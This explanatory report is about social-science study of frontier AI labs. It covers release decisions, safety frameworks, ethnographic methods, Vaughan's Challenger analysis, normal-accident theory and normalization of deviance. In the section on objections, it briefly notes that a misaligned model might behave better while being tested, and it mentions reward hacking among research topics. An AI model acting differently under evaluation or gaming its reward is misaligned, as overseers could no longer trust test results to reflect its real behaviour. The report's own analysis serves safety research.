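# Social science research on AI laboratories and the AI safety field, and its value for reducing catastrophic risk

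## What it means to study AI laboratories as a social scientist

Social science research on AI laboratories examines how staff at the companies building the most capable AI models test a model, argue over the results and decide whether to release it. Related research examines the researchers, funders and nonprofits that specialize in the dangers of such models. Both borrow their methods from sociologists and anthropologists who, from the 1970s on, spent months or years inside biology and physics laboratories. A practical question is whether watching how developers decide is among the best uses of a sociotechnical researcher's time if the aim is to prevent catastrophe.

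Sociotechnical research studies a technology and the people, organizations and rules around it as one system. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, from misuse, accidents or misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend).

### The two objects of study

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The word "lab" can mislead because these companies also have customers, investors and competitors, and their decisions about models are usually also decisions about products.

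The AI safety field consists of the researchers, companies, nonprofits, funders and forums that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with the frontier labs, which employ many safety researchers, so a study of one often covers part of the other. The AI ethics field is a different community of researchers and advocates, who focus on documented harms of AI systems, such as discrimination, and on accountability for them.

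AI safety and AI ethics differ in which questions they consider in scope, as well as in the harms they study. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with fair machine learning, roughly the technical branch of AI ethics. According to the paper, safety researchers asked whether a system could learn human preferences by modelling its uncertainty about them, while fairness researchers asked whether an algorithm could meet standards of fair distribution that human institutions already use. The details are dated (AI safety had no independent conference at the time), but the comparison explains why a social scientist might treat a research field as a culture with habits worth recording.

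### How a frontier lab decides to release a model

A release decision is a developer's choice to ship, delay, restrict or withhold a model. The usual order is training, testing, then sign-off, though the details differ between companies and some steps overlap or repeat.

A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data, and further training then rewards it for useful and acceptable behaviour. Staff choose the data and the behaviour to reward, so their judgement shapes the model before anyone tests it.

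Capability tests measure whether a model can do things that would be dangerous if misused, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it weak instructions, too few tools or too few attempts, so someone has to decide when the testers have tried hard enough.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers, trying to get around the model's safeguards or make it misbehave. The company chooses the testers, sets how much time they have, and decides which failures it must fix before launch.

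The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy linking test results on dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must meet the same standard during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Much depends on who interprets "sufficiently" and how. Frameworks also vary in how much they leave to interpretation. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and deployment safeguards in twelve. It notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

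Even with numbers, assessing risk would still require some judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices align with Californian and European rules, lists the inputs to a risk assessment: model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, consultation with experts and experience with models already in use (OpenAI, 2026). No formula combines these, so people weigh them, probably in meetings and under a deadline.

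At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for written risk reports and external review of them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

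The outcome may be a public release, a release to selected customers, internal deployment (use only within the company), a delay or a refusal. Internal use can begin well before a public launch, and the Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use begins. Some decisions come even earlier. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI kept advanced training paused while it established benchmarks for alignment. A researcher who observed only the launch meeting would miss these earlier decisions.

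Researchers who study hazardous industries use several terms to describe how organizations handle such choices. Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organization treat hazards and raise concerns. Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the Challenger space shuttle. A high-reliability organization is one that runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. To find out whether any of these terms fits a frontier lab, researchers need some view of how the lab works internally.

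### Where the method comes from

Ethnography is the study of a group by long observation and conversation in its own setting. Anthropologists first used it mostly to study societies far from their own. From October 1975 to August 1977, the French philosopher Bruno Latour used it to study a neuroendocrinology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. He and the sociologist Steve Woolgar published the results in 1979 as *Laboratory Life*.

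Latour and Woolgar approached the scientists as strangers would, without assuming that their facts were valid. Their diagram of the laboratory shows animals, chemicals, energy, mail and telephone calls going in, and only articles coming out. Instruments turned samples into figures and curves. The scientists then tried to move a claim from speculation, through versions hedged with names and conditions, to a statement that colleagues took for granted. An observer at a frontier lab could follow a claim in the same way, from ambiguous test transcripts to a report's statement that a model falls below a threshold, and note which qualifications disappeared along the way.

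Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, points out that scholars routinely draw conclusions about science in general from studies of one laboratory, and that this inference is faulty as it stands because what happens in one laboratory may not happen in others. She therefore attempted a replication. More than thirty years after Latour, she observed a gene expression laboratory at the same institute almost weekly for about two years and held 21 interviews. Her material matched the earlier material to what she calls a remarkable degree. That is encouraging, but both were prestigious biology laboratories at the same institute. Researchers would still need to check whether the findings of an ethnography of one AI company hold for its competitors.

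Two sciences can both have "laboratories" and "experiments" but organize the work of establishing a fact quite differently. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) illustrates this by comparing molecular biology with high energy physics. An epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a research community decides what counts as knowledge, and Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues later applied the term to the AI safety field. In the chapter *What Is a Laboratory?*, Knorr Cetina describes a biology laboratory as a permanent workshop identified with its head, where experiments run side by side and blend into one another. At CERN, the European physics centre, the laboratory runs the collider, while separate collaborations of up to 500 physicists each run a detector and interpret its signals. Researchers on one experiment often know little about the others.

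Knorr Cetina's discussion of mock juries in the same chapter is relevant to AI testing, although she was not writing about AI. Psychologists study juries by staging trials with volunteers. Critics object that the setting is artificial and that nobody knows how much this changes people's behavior. Capability tests are also staged, and testers face a similar doubt when they use them to infer what a model will do in ordinary use. An ethnographer could record how a company settles that doubt.

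The anthropologist Diana Forsythe applied the method to AI. In the 1980s and 1990s she worked among the builders of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as formal rules and draw conclusions from them. The builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed a specialist face to face and turned the answers into rules. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989), which she wrote with a computer scientist, gave examples of pitfalls in both the interviewing and the thinking behind it. One weakness was that the builders relied on interviews alone, often with a single expert, and did not watch experts at work. Expert systems tended to fail abruptly on problems just outside their rules. The builders considered this a technical fault, but Forsythe traced it partly to their unstated assumptions about what knowledge is. She also found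 that they systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it.

In a student essay, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy offered another explanation for the first of these findings. He argued that the narrow view of knowledge came from the tools, because people who can only write rules will come to treat knowledge as rules. He added that AI researchers outside expert systems already knew that any way of representing knowledge leaves things out. The objection is fair, and a version of it applies to observations of today's labs, where a practice that looks cultural may have a plain engineering cause. It does not affect the finding about omitted work.

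Forsythe's essays appeared after her death in 1997 as *Studying Those Who Study Us*, and others continued this kind of research. Hoffman, for example, studied how members of two academic AI labs managed the tension between understanding intelligence and building something useful. Frontier labs have far more money at stake than those university groups and more reason to keep outsiders away.

### What each method can show

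Ethnography is the most demanding of the methods in use, and for many questions it is the wrong one.

| Method | What the researcher works from | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Long presence in meetings, message channels and conversation | How a decision takes shape, including steps that participants forget | Whether other teams or companies work the same way |
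| Interviews | Accounts that insiders give, often after the event | Reasons, disagreements and experience across several companies | Habits too familiar to mention, and matters people would rather hide |
| Surveys | The same questions put to many people | How common a view or practice is | Whatever the designer did not think to ask |
| Document analysis | Policies, technical reports, emails, court files | What an organization promised, and when it changed the promise | Whether staff follow the text |
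| Network analysis | Records of who funds, employs, cites or writes with whom | Which people and organizations connect a field, and who stands outside | What a connection means to the people in it |

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah et al., 2026) reports on twelve weeks with three university developers who were building a chatbot to advise teachers. The first author joined the team, attended its daily meetings, read its message channels and logged 70.8 hours of observation. This let her see how the team decided what counted as a "good" answer. Developers and teaching experts wrote the criteria together, but expert time was scarce, so the team generated extra data and had another language model do part of the scoring. A survey sent out at the end might have recorded the final criteria but none of the compromises behind them.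 The study shows that this method works for studying language model development, though we can learn little from it about how a large company handles evidence of danger, because it followed only three people building a teaching tool.

Documents are public and easy to compare, and they reveal change over time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, records that the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. By July it had reached version 3.4. An outsider can follow these changes without asking permission, but cannot see how closely the text matches the work. METR (2025) has published a template framework with example language and blanks to fill in, so two companies could adopt nearly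 identical wording and behave very differently. METR warns that it does not consider the template state of the art or enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### What "most useful" has to mean

In this report, a project is useful to the extent that it lowers catastrophic risk, and scholarly success is a poor guide to that. By Havstad's count, other works had cited *Laboratory Life* more than 16,000 times by July 2019, but a citation count doesn't show whether any laboratory became safer.

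The value of adding one more researcher to this field depends on how much risk that person would reduce, compared with what they would achieve in their best alternative job. Organizational failure could be a leading cause of catastrophe, yet an additional ethnographer could add little if no company would admit one or if journalists and evaluators would have uncovered the same facts anyway. Conversely, the first competent study in a neglected area may be worth more than the fiftieth in a crowded one. The comparison also depends on the person, since a trained fieldworker gives up less by not designing software tests than an engineer would.

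As a rough model, the expected benefit of a laboratory study is a product:

*chance of access × chance of a new finding that bears on a decision × chance that someone acts on it in time × risk reduced if they do*

If, for illustration, the three chances are one in five, one in two and one in five, the study has one chance in fifty of making any difference. To match a project that was certain to succeed, it would have to reduce risk fifty times as much when it worked. If a company invited the researcher in and agreed beforehand to respond to the findings, the first and third chances might each rise to four in five, and the overall chance to about one in three. Most of the disagreement over this kind of research is about how large these chances are and how good the alternatives are.

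## The case that studying laboratory decisions would reduce catastrophic risk

The case for putting social scientists inside frontier labs draws on research into earlier disasters, above all the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It has five premises:

1. Disasters in hazardous industries often have organizational causes. Capable people follow normal procedures and approve something they should have stopped.
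2. Frontier labs share the features that led to those disasters, such as pressure to ship, a technology nobody fully understands, and heavy reliance on their own staff to judge its risks.
3. Test results and published documents rarely reveal these causes, and the people involved often cannot see them either.
4. Sociologists and anthropologists have methods that can find them.
5. Companies, boards or regulators could act on the findings early enough to matter.

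The argument depends most on the third premise. If organizational causes were dangerous but easy to see, the natural response would be stricter audits or better protection for whistleblowers, neither of which requires ethnographic research. The fifth premise is the least supported, and if it is false, even an accurate study would not reduce the risk.

### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

Rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 the seals failed on Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, at first did not see that the joint's design was faulty, then did not fix it once they knew, and finally accepted the danger and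 kept flying. Most people took a simpler story from the investigation, that managers short of money and behind schedule knew the danger and launched anyway.

Vaughan at first believed that story too. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct and meant to give it one chapter of a book. To check that it qualified, she compared the three most controversial rule violations the Commission had identified with NASA's own rules. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three actions had complied with the rules. The chapter grew into the 500-page *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews.

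One of the supposed violations concerned a "launch constraint". In July 1985, after damage to a backup O-ring showed that a primary seal had failed, NASA placed a constraint on later flights. According to the Presidential Commission, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then regularly waived it. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore". But at NASA, a constraint meant that an item needed an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was also astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in charts for the boosters. NASA required those words, and Vaughan found them in the charts for other shuttle parts too.

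Vaughan calls NASA's series of decisions about the O-rings "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The decisions followed the same sequence from flight to flight. Engineers inspecting a returned booster found damage they had not predicted, and NASA formally treated it as a sign of increased risk. The engineers then looked for a cause, ran tests and calculated how much damage the joint could tolerate. On that basis, they and their managers reclassified the problem as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. A safe return turned the decision into a precedent, so the next group to find erosion compared it with the amount NASA had already accepted.

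The trend in booster damage is obvious in hindsight but was hard to see at the time. Most flights came back with none. When damage did appear, engineers usually found a local explanation and made a repair, and the next few flights had no damage. By the time damage was frequent, engineers were used to it. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had written the analyses that justified earlier flights, which does not fit the popular picture of worried engineers and reckless managers.

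Vaughan's explanation has three parts. The first, which she calls the production of culture, is that the engineers and managers working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the joint was safe, one decision at a time. The second, the culture of production, came from outside the group. Engineering training and NASA's tight budgets made it seem ordinary to trade safety against cost and schedule. One booster manager told her that parachute problems took up far more of the working day than the O-rings did, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster, while an eroded ring had no serious economic cost.

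The third part is structural secrecy, meaning that hierarchy and the division of labour can hide a problem even when nobody conceals anything. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had been cut to two pages and a ten-minute presentation, which left out the ambiguous data. Senior reviewers could ask hard questions, but only about what the people below had presented.

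### The night before the launch

Forecasters predicted unprecedented cold for the morning of the Challenger launch, and Thiokol's engineers worried about its effect on the O-rings. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference, which Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes step by step.

The Thiokol engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, so they divided up the charts and faxed them out without checking them as a group. They recommended against launching, but NASA managers found errors in the charts that undercut the recommendation and challenged it more harshly than usual. Thiokol then muted its line for a private discussion, in which its managers overruled the engineers. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch, nobody at the other two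 sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had been expecting a cancellation.

Several participants had relevant information but kept quiet, some out of deference and others because they had not worked on the boosters recently. The Presidential Commission later noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative. The engineers had the data that night to compare temperature with booster damage across all the launches, but they had never charted the two together. After the disaster, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, made that comparison and found a clear correlation.

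Scholars of corporate crime use the term "amoral calculator" for a manager who breaks rules after weighing the gain against the likely penalty. Vaughan rejected this explanation of the Challenger launch because the managers had followed the rules and almost nobody expected a disaster. All but one of the Thiokol engineers left the pre-launch call thinking the booster joint would suffer more damage but the shuttle would survive. The threat of punishment does little to deter people who believe they are acting properly, and replacing them puts new people under the same pressures. Vaughan ended her book by warning that NASA was heading for another accident, and in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia.

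Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, read Vaughan's draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection was fair, because anyone on the call could have asked for a chart of damage against temperature. Vaughan's account explains only why nobody was likely to ask for one.

Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch decision supports the claim that organizational causes are hard to see. She found them largely in internal records that became public only because a presidential commission could demand them. The commission's summary volume had misled her for more than a year. The participants couldn't have told her the whole story either, because most of them learned from her manuscript what had happened at the other two sites on the pre-launch teleconference. An outsider studying a frontier lab could be misled in a similar way, because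 a published safety report is probably more like the summary volume than the internal records.

Vaughan's study gives weaker support to the claim that social scientists could prevent a disaster, because she began it after seven people had died, knew which part had failed, and took ten years to finish.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Even a correct diagnosis is of limited use if no organization can run a dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow came close to arguing that none can in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He claimed that a serious accident will happen sooner or later, however careful the staff, in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot work out in time. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly and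 leaves little room to intervene.

Perrow's model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and a maintenance tag covered the lights showing that another valve was closed. Each fault was minor, but together they gave the operators a false picture of the reactor. In his theory, an extra safety device may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

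Another group of researchers studied organizations that seemed to prove him wrong, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, summarizes what these high-reliability organizations tend to do. They investigate small irregularities, give people overlapping duties so that they check one another, value maintenance as well as innovation, and study failures to improve the system instead of looking for someone to blame. Researchers did much of the original work by observing these organizations directly, so it is a closer precedent for fieldwork at an AI company than Vaughan's archival research.

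Both camps chose cases that suited their theories. Perrow started from accidents, and the high-reliability researchers started from organizations with good safety records, some of which may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a fairer test in the American nuclear arsenal, which had never produced an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental war. The arsenal looked like one of the strongest cases for the high-reliability view, so evidence for Perrow's view there would count for more than another industrial accident.

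Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. A safety device had created the danger, much as Perrow's theory would predict. Sagan also found that military organizations often hid or misread such incidents and so learned little from them. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. A defender of high reliability could reply that someone did stop the planes, and the record of close calls cannot show how much credit belongs to good organization rather than luck.

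This dispute affects what a study of AI laboratories could achieve. If the high-reliability researchers are right, fieldwork might identify practices that other companies could copy. If Perrow is right, fieldwork would be more useful for finding where to build in slack. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once someone has stolen or published them.

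Challenger fits neither theory well. The O-ring was a single part with a known weakness, so its failure did not come from an unexpected interaction between parts. Yet NASA had adversarial reviews, signed records and several safety bodies, which are much of what a high-reliability checklist would include. An auditor who only confirmed that these existed would have rated the agency well.

### Applying the argument to AI companies

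By 2023 people working on AI safety were applying these ideas to AI developers. Some argued that accidents happen even at nuclear reactors, which engineers understand well, while nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces its behaviour. They concluded that developers should expect failures and try to stop them from spreading, for instance by expanding access to a model in stages and having internal auditors report directly to the board.

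People often cite a small accident at OpenAI, in which researchers cleaning up code reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. The model spent the night learning to write sexually explicit text before anyone stopped it. The episode shows that a trivial mistake can go unnoticed for hours, but it isn't an example of normalization of deviance, because nobody had seen the problem earlier and decided to accept it.

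In Vaughan's account of Challenger, NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, and the resulting concern with cost and schedule shaped what its engineers considered reasonable. People who argue for studying laboratory decisions sometimes overlook this and present Challenger as a disaster that happened without competitive pressure, since the space race had cooled by 1986. Frontier labs, which have rivals and investors to think about, probably face more pressure over cost and schedule than NASA did.

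A second version of the case concerns a laboratory's ability to stop. OpenAI and others have proposed using today's models to help make the next generation safe. This plan depends on someone noticing if the next model is too dangerous to run, and on the company then pausing, possibly for a long time. Both steps are difficult for ordinary reasons. Careful procedures are tedious, so staff who doubt the danger will look for ways around them. The warning signs may be subtle, and staff who notice them would have to give up a plan they have worked on for months. During a pause, managers must find something for idle researchers to do, and anyone who disagrees with the pause can leave for a competitor.

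This argument rests more on general experience of organizations than on evidence from AI companies, but a fieldworker can use it to decide what to look for. Examples include whether anyone below the chief executive has the authority to halt a training run, and what the research staff would do the morning after a halt.

Timing is also a problem. An Iowa hospital group that set out to imitate high-reliability organizations reported a large fall in serious errors, but only after about eight years. Hospitals also get clear feedback, because staff can see when a patient has been harmed. If changing an AI company takes nearly as long, a study that begins now may come too late for the models that matter most.

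*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct application of Vaughan's work. It identifies four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters and argues that all four are at work in frontier labs. The first three columns of the table below summarize this argument, and the last lists what an observer inside a company could check.

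| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Sign of it in AI | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Before Challenger, people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between a few labs, and between the United States and China | Who has to prove their case when a test result is ambiguous |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Developers treat passed benchmarks and uneventful releases as evidence of safety | Whether staff cite earlier releases as a reason to shorten a test |
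| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, operators handled anomalies informally and did not report them systematically | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products took priority | What drops out between the raw test results and the summary that executives read |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Whether an outside evaluator has ever changed a decision |

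The evidence in the third column is public and fairly general, and Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and rewritten policies are consistent with a company drifting towards disaster, but also with one learning as it goes. To distinguish the two, they propose checking whether changes to a company's safety framework follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitors' launches, which would suggest drift.

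That test needs only published documents, which slightly weakens the case for fieldwork, but it could easily mislead. A company might loosen a rule the week after a rival's launch because of technical work begun months earlier, and only someone with access to the drafts and meetings would know.

The three disasters also cannot show how likely such drift is to end badly. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they lead to failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. If drift is that common, many organizations must drift for years without a catastrophe, so finding it in a frontier lab would be a weaker warning sign than the comparison with Challenger suggests.

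Kroll and colleagues cover more ground and rely less on Vaughan's theory. They list six lessons that AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters: organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a hurry, suppress bad news, assume a system is safe because its components are, and push responsibility onto users and operators. Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. An internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank, and the risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped bring the bank down. A lab could do something similar by adjusting a capability test after an unwelcome result. The adjustment might be justified, so the reasoning behind it would be worth recording.

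In the paper, Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from AI, which they think draws attention away from harm done by real systems in particular settings. Most of their AI examples involve this kind of harm, such as a healthcare algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were. Their argument may also apply to catastrophic risk, since the mechanisms they describe do not obviously depend on the size of the harm, but they do not make that case themselves.

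Kroll and colleagues offer some evidence that companies can act on organizational findings. Large internet companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Its main tool is an "error budget", the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, delaying new features becomes acceptable despite the drawbacks. Managers can usually override the rule, but the discipline is designed to make that difficult. The method works because an unreliable service hurts the company's own reputation. A catastrophe, however, would mostly harm other people, and Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure for safety has to come from outside.

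There is less evidence that a social scientist would do this kind of work well in a technology company. Kroll and colleagues mention one study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of safety claims. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because the rest of the team treated the dissent as a formality.

### When a few people's beliefs matter

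Jasmine Sun, a writer who documents the culture of Silicon Valley, gives a different reason to study insiders. She told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that because so few people can build frontier AI, their "personal-idiosyncratic belief systems can be quite load bearing". When only a handful of companies compete, one founder's odd convictions may determine what gets built and who can buy it, whereas they would make little difference to the final product in an industry with thousands of competitors.

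Sun's examples include the engineers who designed the early internet around open protocols because they believed networks should connect across borders. When DeepMind was running out of money in its early days, the investor Luke Nosek backed it because he believed artificial general intelligence was possible. Sun also points to Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies despite the commercial incentive. These cases show that beliefs can change large decisions, but she chose them to make that point, and we can't tell from them how often competition would have produced the same result anyway.

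Sun expects different people to make different choices, while Vaughan argued that new managers at NASA would have repeated the old mistakes. Both may be right about different decisions. Personal conviction can influence choices such as whom to sell to or which company to fund. Group habits probably matter more in routine judgements, such as whether the latest odd test result is worse than the last one. A study of leaders' beliefs could rely on interviews and might overlap heavily with good journalism. Long observation has a clearer advantage for studying routine judgements.

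### Two objections

The anthropologist and sociologist Susan Silbey distrusts talk of "safety culture". She reports in *Talking about safety and culture* that more than 2,250 articles used the term between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before and none before 1980. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she finds three ideas of culture in this writing. Some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes people to behave safely, and others as something managers can engineer. A third group, closer to how sociologists and anthropologists use the word, holds that culture emerges from what people do and shapes what they do next, so nobody can fully control it.

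Kroll and colleagues restate her warning in software terms, saying that engineers tend to talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. The danger is that when a researcher reports a weak safety culture, the company will respond with a training course but keep the same deadlines and managers. The course may teach junior employees to speak up, but they still need someone with authority to listen.

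Silbey's objection does little to weaken the case for studying decisions, since researchers would have to closely observe a culture that nobody can install. It does weaken the premise that companies could act on the findings. The more plausible remedies change who has power or how much work people have to do, rather than people's attitudes. Vaughan, for instance, suggested that regulators visit often enough to notice what insiders take for granted, and that they require executives to match their goals to their resources. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies answer safety objections in writing and let those objections bypass managers under pressure to ship.

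The other objection is that experts have no settled account of what failure looks like in AI, and a researcher cannot show that a company has normalized deviance without knowing what it deviated from. An engineer could take a booster apart and measure how much of an O-ring had burned away. When a language model behaves strangely in a test, experts may disagree about whether the cause is a flaw in the test, a harmless quirk or an early sign of misalignment. A misaligned model might also behave better when it is being tested. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are harder to interpret, but argue that this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct failures they do not see. That is a reason to worry about AI, but it does not make normalization easier to identify.

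Safety frameworks provide part of a baseline for detecting changes in a lab's standards, as do staff predictions recorded before a test. NASA's engineers originally predicted no damage to the joints, so Vaughan could trace how far they moved from that expectation. An observer at a frontier lab could likewise record which results evaluators said would worry them, then see how they responded if those results occurred. The observer could establish that the standard had moved, but would need technical colleagues to judge whether the move was a mistake.

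Observers without hindsight would also struggle to know which anomaly to follow. NASA placed more than 700 shuttle parts in the same category of possible catastrophe as the boosters, and described risks as acceptable in paperwork throughout the programme. A sociologist who arrived in 1984 would have had no particular reason to pick the O-rings. She could still have noticed that ten-minute briefings left out the contradictory data, and that senior reviewers depended on the booster group for nearly everything they knew about the boosters. NASA could have fixed both problems without knowing which part would fail.

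## Three rival views of what social scientists should do about AI

A sociologist could accept Vaughan's findings about NASA and still doubt that a frontier lab is the best place for social scientists to work. Some researchers would prefer that they study the hospitals, offices and homes where people use AI. Others think that most social scientists who worry about catastrophe should move into technical, policy or recruitment work. A third group wants social scientists to study the labs, but as critics who do not accept the companies' own account of what is dangerous.

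### Study AI where people use it

A model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. A hospital might use a general-purpose language model to suggest which patients a doctor should see first. Whether that is safe depends on who the patients are, what nurses do when a suggestion looks wrong, and whether anyone checks the suggestions against patients' outcomes. The developer knows little of this when it tests the model. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system in operation, because accidents often come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. If she is right, a lab cannot make AI safe on its own.

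*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 policy brief by Oduro and Kneese from the research institute Data & Society, describes two crashes involving autonomous vehicles. American investigators found that both vehicles had appropriate safety features, but that the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. Someone who inspected only the vehicles might have passed them both. The brief also describes University of Washington researchers who recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to learn how accessible it was, and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results.

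Oduro and Kneese want American government agencies to hire social scientists without also requiring technical skills, and to buy AI systems only from suppliers that have evaluated the social side of their products. An agency can refuse to sign a contract, so this research would affect decisions more directly than most research does.

Older industries already divide the work this way. Airlines run their own safety programmes, and hospitals report side effects that a drug's trials did not reveal. In 2011 American bank regulators told banks to manage the risks of every quantitative model they used, including those they had bought. They also said that each model should be challenged by informed people who had not built it. The European Union's AI Act places duties such as human oversight and monitoring on organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as on the developers.

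Research on past disasters also supports this view. The staff at Three Mile Island and the launch managers at NASA were operating a technology when they made errors or let their standards slip. By analogy, the place to look for normalization of deviance may be a bank or hospital that has used a model for a year without trouble and has gradually stopped checking its output.

People who hold this view also say that hardly anyone is doing the work. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much is being done. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability, and also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words associated with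 eight areas of risk. If a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions.

| Area of risk | Some of the words they searched for | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
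| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour | persuasion, addictive, sycophancy, reward-hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses | advertisements, marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure | audits, model cards, testing standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 |

Together, these areas accounted for about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

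The counts are a rough guide at best. A paper about diagnosing patients would not appear under medicine unless its title or abstract contained one of the few search terms. The percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, much of which has nothing to do with safety, so they do not mean that only 4% of the companies' safety research concerned these areas. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which often include safety tests. The collection ends in March 2025 and leaves out later work.

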